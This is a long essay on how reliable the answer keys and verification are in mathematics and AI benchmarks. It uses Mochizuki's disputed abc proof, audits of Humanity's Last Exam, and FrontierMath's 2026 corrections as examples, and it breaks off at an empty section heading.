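In August 2012 Mochizuki, a number theorist at Kyoto University, posted four papers on his website, about 500 pages in all. They use inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT), which he had developed alone. Anyone who wanted to judge the proof first had to learn the theory and much of his earlier work. Most number theorists could not tell whether the proof was correct. A few mathematicians who learned the material say that it is, including Yuichiro Hoshi and Go Yamashita, who now work with Mochizuki on formalising the proof.

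O'Neil, a mathematician who writes the blog *mathbabe*, argued three months after the release that there was no proof yet. In her view, an argument becomes a proof only when its author can readily convince other mathematicians, and convincing them is the author's job. Mochizuki, however, contrasts "social/political dynamics" with "mathematical truth" in his 2025 *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)*. He has a point, because an argument can be valid before anyone else understands it. Until then, though, only its author can vouch for it.

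The most specific objection came from two German mathematicians, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix. In 2018, the year Scholze won a Fields Medal, they spent a week in Kyoto arguing with Mochizuki and then wrote a report called *Why abc is still a conjecture* (鹭羽, 2026, *Claude一口气连破8大世纪猜想，横扫数论界*). They objected to Corollary 3.12 in Mochizuki's third paper, the inequality from which he derives the abc conjecture.

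Mochizuki's argument uses many copies of the same mathematical objects and compares quantities that belong to different copies. Comparing them requires deciding how the copies correspond, much as comparing prices in two currencies requires an exchange rate. Scholze and Stix argued that fixing these correspondences consistently introduces extra factors that make the inequality too weak to be useful. They concluded that small changes would not save the proof.

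Mochizuki replied that Scholze and Stix had simplified his theory until it was no longer the same theory. He maintains that the copies must be kept distinct, and that they discarded the relations the proof depends on by identifying the copies with one another. His 2025 report still attributes the objections to misunderstandings and devotes a section to this identification of copies.

The disagreement is about whether keeping the copies apart makes any mathematical difference. If it does, Scholze and Stix refuted only a simplified version of the proof. They did work with a simplification, and several people who spent years on the full theory accept the proof. If it makes no difference, Corollary 3.12 has no proof. The critics' best evidence is that most specialists outside Mochizuki's circle still see no discarded detail that would change the result, although he has had a week of discussion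 and eight more years to show the critics one.

Kirti Joshi of the University of Arizona disagrees with both sides. Joshi thinks that Mochizuki was right to look for many distinct versions of the same arithmetic, but that a theorem Mochizuki relies on gives no usable way to produce them. Joshi has built a theory to provide one. In *FAQ about the proof of the abc-conjecture* (2025), Joshi presents the result as a proof of abc that draws on Mochizuki's papers, but his work has not ended the dispute.

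### Publication and formalisation

In April 2020, nearly eight years after the proof's release, Yirka (2020) reported in *Mochizuki's inter-universal Teichmüller proof has been published* that the journal *Publications of the Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences* had accepted it. Mochizuki was the journal's editor-in-chief, but other editors handled the papers, which appeared in 2021. Publication did little to settle whether the proof was correct, because journals keep referees' reports confidential and outsiders could not find out how the referees had satisfied themselves about Corollary 3.12.

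Mochizuki now hopes to make his case in Lean. *On the Formalization of IUT* (2026) treats formalisation as a means of communication as well as verification, and gives skeletal code for the step that leads to Corollary 3.12. This code sets out how the pieces of the argument should fit together, but the proofs still have to be written. The LANA Project at Japan's ZEN Mathematics Center separately aims to check the theory in Lean. The centre acknowledges that mathematicians worldwide have not reached a consensus on the theory.

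A completed Lean proof of the abc conjecture would settle whether the conjecture is true, even if Mochizuki's critics never understood IUT, because they would only need to check the final statement and the axioms. An unfinished attempt would settle much less, because the obstacle might be a flaw in the theory or just the work of writing it out in Lean.

In early December 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who had released a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, announced that he, a colleague and the company's AI model Claude had proved the abc conjecture and several other famous conjectures. According to 鹭羽, this version of the abc conjecture is stronger than the usual one because it includes an explicit formula for the constant in the bound. The proofs were not yet public on 8 December. Hunt (2026), in *Levent Alpöge*, describes the release as 41 Lean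 files of statements, with "sorry", Lean's marker for a missing proof, in place of the proofs. Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026) quotes Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, who wrote, "It's just statements at present, no proofs." Litt expected the proofs to follow shortly, and Alpöge said they would.

### Exhausted referees and divided referees

Hales's referees agreed about the method and knew which parts they had not checked. They lacked labour, and twenty work-years of it eventually settled the conjecture. More labour of the same kind would not settle the dispute over Mochizuki's papers, because Scholze and Stix say they have read enough to see that the step fails, while Mochizuki says that it works and that they have misread it.

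The maker of an answer key could use a panel's verdict even if the referees were too exhausted to finish checking. If specialists were 99% sure of each answer in a key of 100 questions, and their confidence was justified, on average one answer would be wrong. That is far better than the roughly 18% expert disagreement in part of Humanity's Last Exam. The maker could publish the confidence level beside each answer and spend any remaining money on checking the least certain ones. Using the 1998 manuscript as a model solution would be riskier because part of its argument was incomplete, as was part of the argument in Wiles's 1993 manuscript.

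A divided panel gives the maker no such number. If half of qualified people accept a proof and half reject it, recording 50% confidence would misrepresent them, because nearly all are close to certain. A majority vote of three would always produce a mark, but a second panel of three, drawn at random from the same people, would give the opposite mark half the time. Real panels are not drawn at random, and one made up of Mochizuki's collaborators would pass his proof, while one chosen by Scholze and Stix would probably fail it.

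The benchmark's maker should either leave such an item out of the score or label it as disputed and name the disputed step. The label "uncertain", which the auditors of Humanity's Last Exam used, is too broad because the maker can't tell from it whether to pay for more hours of checking or wait for specialists to resolve a disagreement.

As with Fermat's Last Theorem, an answer key with only the short answer, π/√18 for the Kepler conjecture, would have been correct even while the referees could not settle the proof. If Alpöge releases his proofs and Lean accepts them, a key could also list the abc conjecture as true. That key still could not be used to grade Mochizuki's papers, because another proof of the conjecture would not show whether his argument for Corollary 3.12 is valid.

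## Humanity's Last Exam: expert questions with wrong answers

An exam that asks only for short answers avoids the refereeing problems of Hales's and Mochizuki's proofs, but its scores depend entirely on the answer key. GPQA, one such exam, had other specialists answer every question. Humanity's Last Exam instead tried each question on AI models and kept those the models got wrong. Later audits found that many of its reference answers were wrong.

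### GPQA and its second experts

GPQA ("graduate-level Google-proof Q&A"), which David Rein and colleagues released in 2023, contains 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The question writers held doctorates or were working towards them. A second specialist in the same field answered each question without seeing the key and commented on the question. The writer then revised it, and another specialist answered the new version. Finally, three non-experts with similar training in other fields tried the question with unrestricted web access, spending more than half an hour on average.

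The specialists chose the keyed answer 65% of the time and the non-experts 34%, while guessing among four options would give 25%. The gap between the groups is good evidence that the questions required expertise. The 65% is harder to interpret, because a specialist who disagrees with the key may have made a mistake, may work in a neighbouring area or may be right. When Rein and colleagues discounted clear mistakes that specialists recognised after reading the explanation, the figure rose to 74%, which still left about a quarter of the specialists' answers in conflict with the key.

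A stricter subset, GPQA Diamond, keeps 198 questions that specialists could answer and most non-experts could not. Leading models scored above 90% on it by the end of 2025, so it no longer distinguishes between the strongest systems. But its design helped keep out wrong answer keys, because specialists would usually disagree with a wrong key, which would exclude the question.

### How Humanity's Last Exam was built

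The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, and the data company Scale AI wanted much harder questions on many more subjects. They describe how they collected them in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions wrote the 2,500 public questions, 41% of which are in mathematics. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper.

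Contributors submitted each question with its answer and a written rationale. The submission platform then tested the question on several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. A question with an exact answer passed only if every model failed. For multiple-choice questions, the organisers allowed one model to succeed, since it could have picked the right answer by chance. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

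Reviewers with graduate degrees then read the questions in their own fields. Each question received one to three reviews, mostly to help the contributor improve it. Organisers and expert reviewers chose the final questions from about 6,000 candidates. But Phan and colleagues told reviewers they did not have to verify a rationale in full if this would take more than five minutes.

Under the five-minute limit, checking all 13,000 questions once would take fewer than 1,100 hours. Solving them at three hours each would have taken 39,000 hours, about as long as the Flyspeck team spent on its formal proof of the Kepler conjecture. The organisers could have waited and checked only the final 2,500 at the same rate, which would have taken about 7,500 hours.

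The organisers looked for errors after selecting the questions, by auditing samples and paying the public to report mistakes. The auditors were students from leading American universities, who solved each sampled question in full. When an auditor objected to an answer, the organisers discussed it with the auditor and the question's author until they agreed. From the first round of 200 questions, the organisers identified signs of possible error, such as answers that relied on rounded numbers and contributors whose questions reviewers had often rejected. They removed or revised similar questions before the second round, which produced the estimate of 15.4% expert disagreement.

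Routine grading could not have exposed these errors because the grader, OpenAI's o3-mini, compared each model's answer with the key and was instructed not to solve the problem or argue for a different answer.

### FutureHouse's audit and the makers' reply

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, published an audit of the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. Its agent Crow compared the answers and rationales with published research, and independent specialists also took part (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). FutureHouse found that peer-reviewed work directly contradicted 29 ± 3.7% of the answers, or about 93 questions, and supported about 50%. The other 20% or so depended on how one read the question.

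One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The listed answer was oganesson, an artificial element of which physicists have made only a handful of atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid, that it may be too reactive to count as noble, and that published tables of the Earth's noble gases leave it out. It thought the rule that models had to fail the questions had encouraged contributors to write trick questions like this one. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse also released a smaller set of vetted questions.

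The makers responded with the review that put expert disagreement in biology, chemistry and health at about 18%. They calculated that the rate would have been 25% if a single dissenting reviewer had been enough to count against an answer. The reviewers therefore cleared, after discussion, more than a quarter of the answers that at least one of them had rejected. In several cases one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that the others had missed.

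*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* gives two more reasons why outsiders might reject a correct answer. Some questions draw on the contributor's own experiments, which a literature search may not confirm. Even if true, this is a weak defence of a benchmark question. If only the contributor has seen the evidence, nobody else can tell whether the answer key is right, and the question lies above the benchmark's difficulty ceiling.

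The makers also point out that some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible of the listed options, while external reviewers looked for a source that proved the answer. This difference matters for a question about what adult snakeflies, a group of predatory insects, have been recorded eating. The answer key gives nectar. According to the rationale, the pollen, leaves and aphids among the other options all come from New Zealand plants, and snakeflies do not live in New Zealand, so nectar is the most likely option left. However, FutureHouse searched for any record of a snakefly eating nectar and found no good one. Since the question asks what has been recorded, FutureHouse has the better case here.

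### HLE-Verified

*HLE-Verified* re-examined all 2,500 questions. The paper comes from Alibaba, which also develops the Qwen models. Its auditors worked in two stages, trying to repair faulty questions as well as find them.

In the first stage, outside specialists judged the question, the answer and the rationale separately. Several AI models also attempted each question eight times, and the auditors looked more closely at questions where strong models consistently disagreed with the answer key. Internal experts made the final decision and accepted a question unchanged only if they had positive reasons to think both the question and its answer were sound. They accepted 668 questions (27%) unchanged.

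In the second stage, two teams of specialists independently proposed repairs, AI models suggested others, and internal experts chose or combined the proposals. A repair had to preserve what the question was meant to test. The auditors repaired and approved 1,143 questions (46%) and marked 689 (28%) as uncertain. They attempted repairs only in mathematics and the sciences, where they thought they could settle what was correct, and tended to mark questions from other subjects as uncertain.

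The 46% is much higher than the share of wrong answers because it includes questions with a correct answer but a faulty rationale, and a faulty rationale does not affect scores. *HLE-Verified* also reports how models performed on the text-only questions before and after the repairs, with separate results for those where the auditors edited the question or the answer.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, after repairs | Edited questions, original | Edited questions, after repairs | Unedited questions (calculated) |
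|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% | 32% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% | 24% |

These scores give a rough estimate of how many questions the auditors edited. GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the edited questions and 10 points overall. If its results on the other questions stayed the same, the edited ones make up 9.95/38.04, or 26%, of the total. The same calculation gives about 26% for four of the other six models in the comparison, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two. Some of the edits only fixed notation, particularly in computer science, where formatting accounted for 95% of the faults in question statements. Edited questions with wrong keys therefore make up less than 26% of the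 total, though some of the uncertain questions may also have wrong keys.

The repairs raised every model's score but left their order unchanged, as expected if no model was especially likely to match the wrong answer keys. They also made the models look less overconfident. Models taking Humanity's Last Exam give a confidence level with each answer, and the calibration error measures how far their confidence departs from their actual accuracy. On the edited questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 points. Some of the apparent overconfidence had come from confident, correct answers that the key marked wrong.

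AI models helped with the repairs, and some of the auditors' prompts included earlier model answers. This may have pushed some corrected answer keys towards answers that models tend to give. The Qwen model in the comparison gained no more than its competitors, so there is no sign that the repairs favoured Alibaba's own system, but they could have inflated the gains of all the models.

### A faulty question, step by step

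One of the repaired questions concerns speculative decoding, a method for making language models faster. A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In speculative decoding, a small "draft" model proposes several tokens and a larger "target" model checks them together. If the draft model gives a token the probability *P*(draft) and the target model gives it *P*(target), the algorithm accepts the token with probability

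min(1, *P*(target) / *P*(draft))

If the draft model assigns 0.6 and the target model 0.3, for example, the algorithm accepts the token half the time.

The question was what the expected acceptance rate is when the same model is used in both roles. The two probabilities are then equal, so their ratio is 1 and the algorithm accepts every token. The correct answer is exactly 1, but the answer in the key was "less than 1".

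The contributor's rationale relied on a real fact about computer hardware. A graphics processor uses different routines to process one token and to process several together, and the routines round numbers slightly differently. If rounding turned the target model's 0.6 into 0.5999, the algorithm would accept the token with probability 0.9998. The rate measured on a real machine might therefore be slightly below 1, and the original key would be defensible if the question had asked about such a measurement. *HLE-Verified* treats the expected rate as a property of the algorithm, which does not involve rounding.

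A reviewer with five minutes could easily have accepted this rationale, since its statement about rounding is true. The model test would not have helped either, because a model that worked out the textbook answer would have counted as failing, and the question would have looked suitably difficult.

Other questions leave out information the solver needs. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* describes a physics question that uses Basquin's law, which relates the stress on a material to the number of loading cycles it survives. The solver has to assume a maximum number of cycles. The answer key uses ten million, but one million is equally standard, so a model can reason correctly and still be marked wrong. Three more questions describe imaginary universes without giving enough rules to determine an answer.

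### Why the audits disagree

| Audit | Questions examined | What counted against a question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers' general audit | samples of 200 from all subjects | disagreement that remained after discussion with the author | 15.4% |
| Makers' targeted review | a biology, chemistry and health subset | disagreement among several reviewers after the author's reply | about 18% |
| The same review, recounted | the same subset | one dissenting reviewer | 25% |
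| FutureHouse | 321 in chemistry and biology | direct conflict with published research | 29% |
| *The Answer Is Not the Argument* | 99 in physics | a wrong or unphysical reference answer | 16% |
| *HLE-Verified* | all 2,500 | any repairable fault, including in the rationale | 46% repaired, 28% uncertain |

Most of the disagreement comes from what the auditors counted. The recount raised the makers' figure by seven points without anyone reviewing more questions. If discussion had cleared the same proportion of FutureHouse's contradicted answers, its 29% would have fallen to about 21%, close to the makers' 18%. This estimate is rough because FutureHouse did not simply count dissenting reviewers and the two groups did not examine exactly the same questions.

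FutureHouse's standard might reject a correct answer that nobody has published, and the makers' standard might keep a wrong one. Under the makers' standard, the author takes part in the discussion and usually knows more about the question than the reviewer does, so an author who argues well can talk the reviewer out of a valid objection.

The auditors' expertise also matters. Most of the physics questions that *HLE-Verified* assessed remained uncertain, but in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, physicists identified the wrong answer keys among the 99 questions they read closely. They had excluded questions with images, multiple-choice questions and those that tested factual recall, so their 16% figure can't be generalized to all the physics questions.

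Allowing for these differences, all the audits are compatible with an error rate of about 15% to 25% for the whole exam. Even 15% is high for an exam written by specialists, and the way the makers selected questions helps explain the errors.

### How the filter collects wrong keys

Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, of which 950 are sound and 50 have wrong answer keys. The organisers discard every question where the models' answers match the key. If the models can solve 80% of the sound questions, 190 of those remain. The models do not match the wrong keys, so all 50 faulty questions remain too. Faulty questions made up 5% of the submissions, but they make up 21% of the 240 questions that are left.

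With better models, fewer sound questions survive but just as many faulty ones do. If *w* is the share of submissions with wrong keys and *p* is the share of sound questions that the models solve, as in the earlier score formula, then

faulty share after filtering = *w* / (*w* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *p*))

| Sound questions solved by the models | Sound questions left | Faulty questions left | Faulty share | Questions to check for each sound one |
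|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 950 | 50 | 5% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% | 1.1 |
| 80% | 190 | 50 | 21% | 1.3 |
| 95% | 47.5 | 50 | 51% | 2.1 |
| 99% | 9.5 | 50 | 84% | 6.3 |

When the models solve 95%, just over half of the remaining questions are faulty, even though the contributors are as careful as before. The last column shows the checking time for each sound question found. If each question takes three hours to check, specialists would spend about four hours per sound question when the models solve 80%, and about 19 hours when they solve 99%.

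Testing each question on several models has a similar effect to using a stronger one, because a single success eliminates a question. The effect is weaker if models sometimes match the wrong keys, for instance because they repeat the contributor's mistake. If they matched 40% of the wrong keys, 30 faulty questions would remain instead of 50, and the faulty share in the 95% case would be 39%.

The real filter was about as strict as the one in the 80% case, passing about 13,000 of the 70,000 attempts, or 19%. If 3% of the attempts had wrong answer keys and all of those passed, 2,100 of the 13,000 questions would be faulty, or 16%, almost exactly the makers' final estimate. An error rate of 3% would be respectable for difficult questions that nobody had yet checked. The match is partly luck, since reviewers later removed many questions and some attempts were probably new versions of old ones.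 Contributors who kept revising a question until the models failed could also have made it wrong or ambiguous.

The scores in *HLE-Verified* can test this explanation. If faulty questions passed because their answer keys were wrong, many should be fairly easy once corrected, since they never had to be hard enough to defeat a model. After the repairs, Grok 4.1 answered 43% of the edited questions correctly and about 24% of the others. GPT-5.2 scored 52% and 40%. Gemini 3 Pro did about equally well on both. The comparison is somewhat biased towards higher scores on the edited questions, because models helped to repair them and the unedited group still includes questions whose validity is uncertain. Even so, the results fit the selection effect much better than the idea that the hardest questions are the most likely to contain mistakes.

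As models improve, wrong answer keys account for a larger share of their apparent failures. If 15.4% of the keys are wrong and models never match them, wrong keys cause about a quarter of the apparent failures of a model that scores 40%, and more than 60% of those of a model that scores 75%. The makers expect models to eventually reach the "noise ceiling", the highest score possible given the wrong keys, and have announced HLE-Rolling, a version that they will update with corrections and new questions.

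Other benchmark makers still keep only questions that models get wrong. *KMMMU* (2026), a collection of Korean exam questions with images, started with 68,214 questions that people had checked against official sources. It then removed duplicates and every question that any of four models answered correctly, which left 3,466, about 5%. Checking before the filter is sensible, but the checking has to be extremely accurate. If 1% of the original answer keys were wrong and all of those questions passed the filter, they would make up about a fifth of the final benchmark.

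Model failure is more useful for deciding which answer keys to recheck. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, flagged every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly and compared it with the original exam materials. The comparison found two wrong keys in a 28-question high-school exam. The other flagged questions were hard, depended on images or referred to other questions that the models were not given.

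*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) used a looser filter, letting contributors keep a question that up to three of five models had answered correctly. A model that reaches the keyed answer without seeing it provides some independent support for the key. A question in Humanity's Last Exam could not have this support if every model had to get it wrong. In the Leipzig benchmark, questions that no model solved went back to their contributors for another review. Contributors also had to write full solutions, and in several cases they found a mistake in their own answer by doing so.

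## FrontierMath: an answer key with errors in 42% of its problems

Humanity's Last Exam let reviewers stop checking a rationale after five minutes. Epoch AI took more care with FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems, and had expert mathematicians review every problem. When it announced the benchmark in November 2024, it estimated that about 1 problem in 20 contained an error. In June 2026, after an audit that used AI models to check the problems, Epoch corrected or removed 42% of them.

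### Problems with answers a program can compare

More than 60 mathematicians wrote the original problems, according to *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024). Each problem had to be new and have one definite answer, such as a large whole number, a matrix or a formula. One of the published samples asks for a polynomial of degree 19 with a particular structure.

*AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article in the Chinese outlet QbitAI, describes the four tiers of FrontierMath problems. Tier 1 is close to hard undergraduate and olympiad problems, Tier 2 to advanced graduate work and Tier 3 to the exploratory research of early doctoral students. Epoch added Tier 4 in July 2025. Its writers, mostly professors and postdocs, each did a research project of up to several weeks and condensed the result into a question with a checkable answer.

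A model can reason at length and run its own Python code. It then submits a short Python function that returns its answer, and a program compares that answer with the key. Each function can run for at most 30 seconds, so marking all 338 problems in the current version takes less than three hours. A mathematician who spent three hours on each written solution would need about 1,000 hours, or 25 working weeks, to mark one model's attempt at the test.

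Short answers can be guessed, so reviewers checked that nobody had more than a 1% chance of guessing the answer without doing the mathematics. This rules out blind guesses but not shortcuts, which the program still gives credit for if the answer is correct. When Tier 4 came out, models had solved only three of its problems, and henry reports that these solutions relied on correct assumptions that the models had not properly justified. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote one of the problems, said that earlier models had tended to look for numerical shortcuts.

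It also gives credit for any answer that matches the key, even if the key is wrong. Someone still has to check the key, which takes a specialist hours or days per FrontierMath problem.

### The estimate of 1 in 20

Epoch's reviewers checked each problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty. Epoch then arranged second reviews of a random sample and estimated that about 1 in 20 problems needed correction. Besiroglu and colleagues compared this with the error rate of ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled photographs. They promised more reviews and larger rewards for people who reported errors.

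If 42% is the true error rate, and the problems sampled for second review were about as faulty as the rest, the second reviews caught about 5 of the 42 faulty problems in every 100, or one in eight.

Bad luck in drawing the sample can't explain a miss of that size. Even with a sample of only 20 problems, the chance of drawing at most one faulty problem would have been about 1 in 3,500. The reviewers must have approved many faulty problems, unless their standard was much more lenient than the later audit's.

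Each additional reviewer of the same kind would have helped only a little. If each independently catches an eighth of the errors, it takes six reviewers to find half. Real reviewers would do worse, because some errors are harder to see and reviewers tend to miss the same ones.

### Three faulty problems in January 2026

The first corrections to draw attention to the answer key came from ordinary testing. Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems while evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, as it reported in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. The change log in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains the faults.

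In one problem, the grading program had marked correct answers from five OpenAI models or settings as wrong, so Epoch could regrade their old answers. In the other, the problem statement contained an error, so Epoch had to rewrite it and rerun every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4. Only two of them solved the corrected problem. Epoch scores Tier 4 on 48 private problems, so the two errors together could lower a model's score by up to 4.2 percentage points.

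The third fault was in one of Epoch's published sample problems. Several models had answered 281,718,171,540, which was correct for the question as printed, but the problem's author had meant to ask something slightly different. Models don't arrive at the same twelve-digit number by chance, so their agreement was already a sign that something was wrong with the problem.

### The audit and version 2

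OpenAI, which paid for FrontierMath and can see most of it, found more errors than expected during its own tests, henry reports. Epoch then started an independent audit. It used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to look for suspicious problems, which mathematicians then rechecked one at a time.

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that a review had flagged "fatal errors in about a third of problems". Epoch believed most of the flags were valid and held back new scores until people had finished checking. It released version 2 on 12 June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) gives the number of changes in each part.

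| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Corrected or removed | 43% | 38% | 42% |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |

The final count of 147 is about 30 higher than the May notice's figure of a third of the 350 problems, or about 117. The checking after May therefore added problems to the list the models had flagged, rather than only removing some. Either the mathematicians found more errors themselves or the models flagged more in further passes.

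Errors in Tier 4, the hardest tier, were harder to repair than those in the lower tiers, though Tier 4 did not have the highest error rate. Epoch removed 7 of the 19 faulty problems in Tier 4 and 5 of the 128 in the lower tiers. An author can often fix a graduate-level problem by adding a condition or redoing a calculation, but a mistake in several weeks of research may leave no question worth asking, or none that anyone can answer with confidence.

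### Why a second specialist misses what a model finds

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical". They are critical because each problem has a short answer, which a program checks against the key. If a problem's author gets one sign wrong, the key holds a different number, and the program marks every correct answer wrong. A referee who finds the same slip in a proof can ask the author to fix it, and the proof may survive.

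A reviewer can easily overlook such a slip. Solving a Tier 4 problem from scratch might take days, so a reviewer with an afternoon can only read the author's solution and judge whether each step looks right. Even an afternoon would be a long review by the field's standards. *Every Benchmark is Broken* reports that reviewers of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a carefully checked test of AI agents, spent an average of three hours on each task.

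The reviewer also shares the author's habits. Suppose a problem asks how many graphs have four points. The answer is 64 if the points are labeled and 11 if they aren't. A combinatorialist who has just read the author's solution knows which was meant and may not notice that the question doesn't specify. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* that tasks written by experts often contain implicit assumptions like this, which human annotators cannot reliably catch. They built an AI agent to look for these assumptions.

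Some faults lie outside the mathematics, as the broken grading program in January did. *Every Benchmark is Broken* describes a programming benchmark whose makers, olympiad medallists, left out the official test cases they had meant to use. The replacements let some incorrect programs pass. A specialist reviewing the questions would have had no reason to check the test cases. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* lists formatting errors among the faults that cause graders to reject correct answers.

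A model, by contrast, can attempt each problem without seeing the author's solution, as many times as the budget allows. If ten attempts produce ten different numbers, the model probably can't solve the problem. If they all produce the same large number and the key has a different one, the key is wrong, the wording is ambiguous or the model keeps making the same mistake. Epoch required answers that are hard to guess so that models couldn't score by guessing, which also makes separate attempts unlikely to agree by chance.

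This method could not have worked in 2024, when the best models solved less than 2% of the problems and their answers differed from nearly every key, right or wrong. The next table shows what could have been learned from a model's failures at different levels of ability, given 147 faulty problems and 203 sound ones. It assumes that models never match the key on a faulty problem.

| Sound problems the model solves | Sound problems it fails | Faulty problems it fails | Share of failures that point to a fault |
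|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 199 | 147 | 42% |
| 50% | 102 | 147 | 59% |
| 87% | 26 | 147 | 85% |
| 98% | 4 | 147 | 97% |

The same arithmetic applies to the filter in Humanity's Last Exam, but here it helps the auditors because they are looking for the faulty problems.

Even at 87%, one failure in seven is the model's own mistake, so somebody has to decide which of the two answers is right. Judging a flagged error takes less time than finding it. Suppose a specialist needs a day to solve a problem but two hours to judge a specific objection. Solving all 350 problems again would take about 70 working weeks, while judging 117 flags would take about six. For each faulty problem, the mathematicians also had to establish the right answer, reword the question so that it had one, or drop the problem.

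### Scores before and after

Every model's score rose in version 2, and the ranking stayed similar. Both results are consistent with errors in the answer key having lowered every model's score by about the same amount. The original version ranked the models' mathematical ability reasonably well but was a poor measure of how much mathematics they could do.

The errors made little difference at first. A model that solved 2% of the original problems would have solved at most about 3.5% of the sound ones. By October 2025, the errors mattered a good deal. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI looked for the highest score that models could then reach with repeated attempts. Models had solved 57% of the problems at least once, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, and extra attempts added very little. After 32 runs, GPT-5 had solved only one problem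 that no other run had solved.

That plateau looked like a limit on the models' ability. Eight months later, Epoch corrected or removed 43% of the problems in Tiers 1–3, the same share that no model had solved. The two groups can't be identical, since some unsolved problems were certainly sound. ChatGPT Agent, the only model in the comparison with web search, solved 14 that no other model had. Models may also have solved some problems whose faults did not affect the answer. Still, errors probably made a large share of the unsolved problems impossible to get right.

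The same uncertainty affects the last record on the old version. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1–3, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. It had solved about 87% of the sound problems if it never matched the key on a faulty one, or 50% if the faults made no difference to its score. In June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led version 2 with 87% on Tiers 1–3, so the corrected key could in principle account for the entire rise between the two records.

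On Tier 4 it could not. This table gives the record at several dates.

| Date | Model | Version | Tier 4 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | best model at launch | 1 | about 5% |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 1 | 13% |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 1 | 31% |
| first half of 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 1 | 38% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 88% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 98% |

Because 38% of the problems were faulty, GPT-5.4 Pro solved at most about 60% of the sound ones. If the corrected problems were about as hard as the others, the new key therefore accounts for at most about 23 of the 50 points between GPT-5.4 Pro and Fable 5, and better models account for the rest.

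The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which describes Tier 4 as saturated. henry gives the figure as 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 private problems. Epoch also declared the tier saturated in September, after Astra solved Pantone's problem, the only one that no model had solved before. Pantone said that this time the model's solution was close to his own. A sample page had carried a warning that AI might not solve some of these problems for decades. The tier lasted 14 months, and for 11 of those months more than a third of its problems were faulty.

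### Models correcting the key that grades them

This kind of audit is circular, because models helped correct the answer key that Epoch now uses to grade models. Epoch responds that people made the decisions. It published no new scores based only on the models' flags, and it screened the problems with models from two rival companies so that one company's models could not determine which problems the mathematicians reviewed.

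This is a good safeguard against false alarms. A mathematician can reject a bad argument for changing an answer, and mathematics leaves less room for persuasion than the disputed questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The safeguard is weaker when the argument is plausible but wrong. A reviewer who starts from the model's objection can be misled by it, much as one who starts from the author's solution can be. Showing the reviewer both answers without saying which was the model's would reduce that risk.

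The models flag a problem when their answer differs from the key, so they miss any problem on which they make the same mistake as its author. Before the audit, a wrong key usually lowered a strong model's score, but the wrong keys most likely to remain afterward are those that mark a model's wrong answer correct. If one of the 41 private problems in Tier 4 had such a key, a mathematician who made no mistakes would score 97.6%, the same as GPT-6 Astra, and a model that made the author's mistake could score 100%.

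There is some evidence that the damage is small. The similar rankings suggest that the corrections did not favour the companies whose models did the screening, although the corrections could have raised every model's score a little. Models have also now matched the key at least once on every Tier 4 problem. For the 31 problems that Epoch left unchanged, this supports the key, because the problem's author and a model reached the same hard-to-guess answer. The support is weaker for the 12 corrected problems, because a model may have suggested the answer that later models matched.

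Problem authors can check a solution without relying on the answer key. After GPT-5.2 Pro solved a topology problem by Joel Hass, he proposed a harder version, which the model also solved. The number theorist Ken Ono reviewed the solution to his own problem and was generally favourable, with a reservation about its rigour. Such reviews test the reasoning as well as the answer, but they take up the expert time that short answers were meant to save.

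### OpenAI's funding and access

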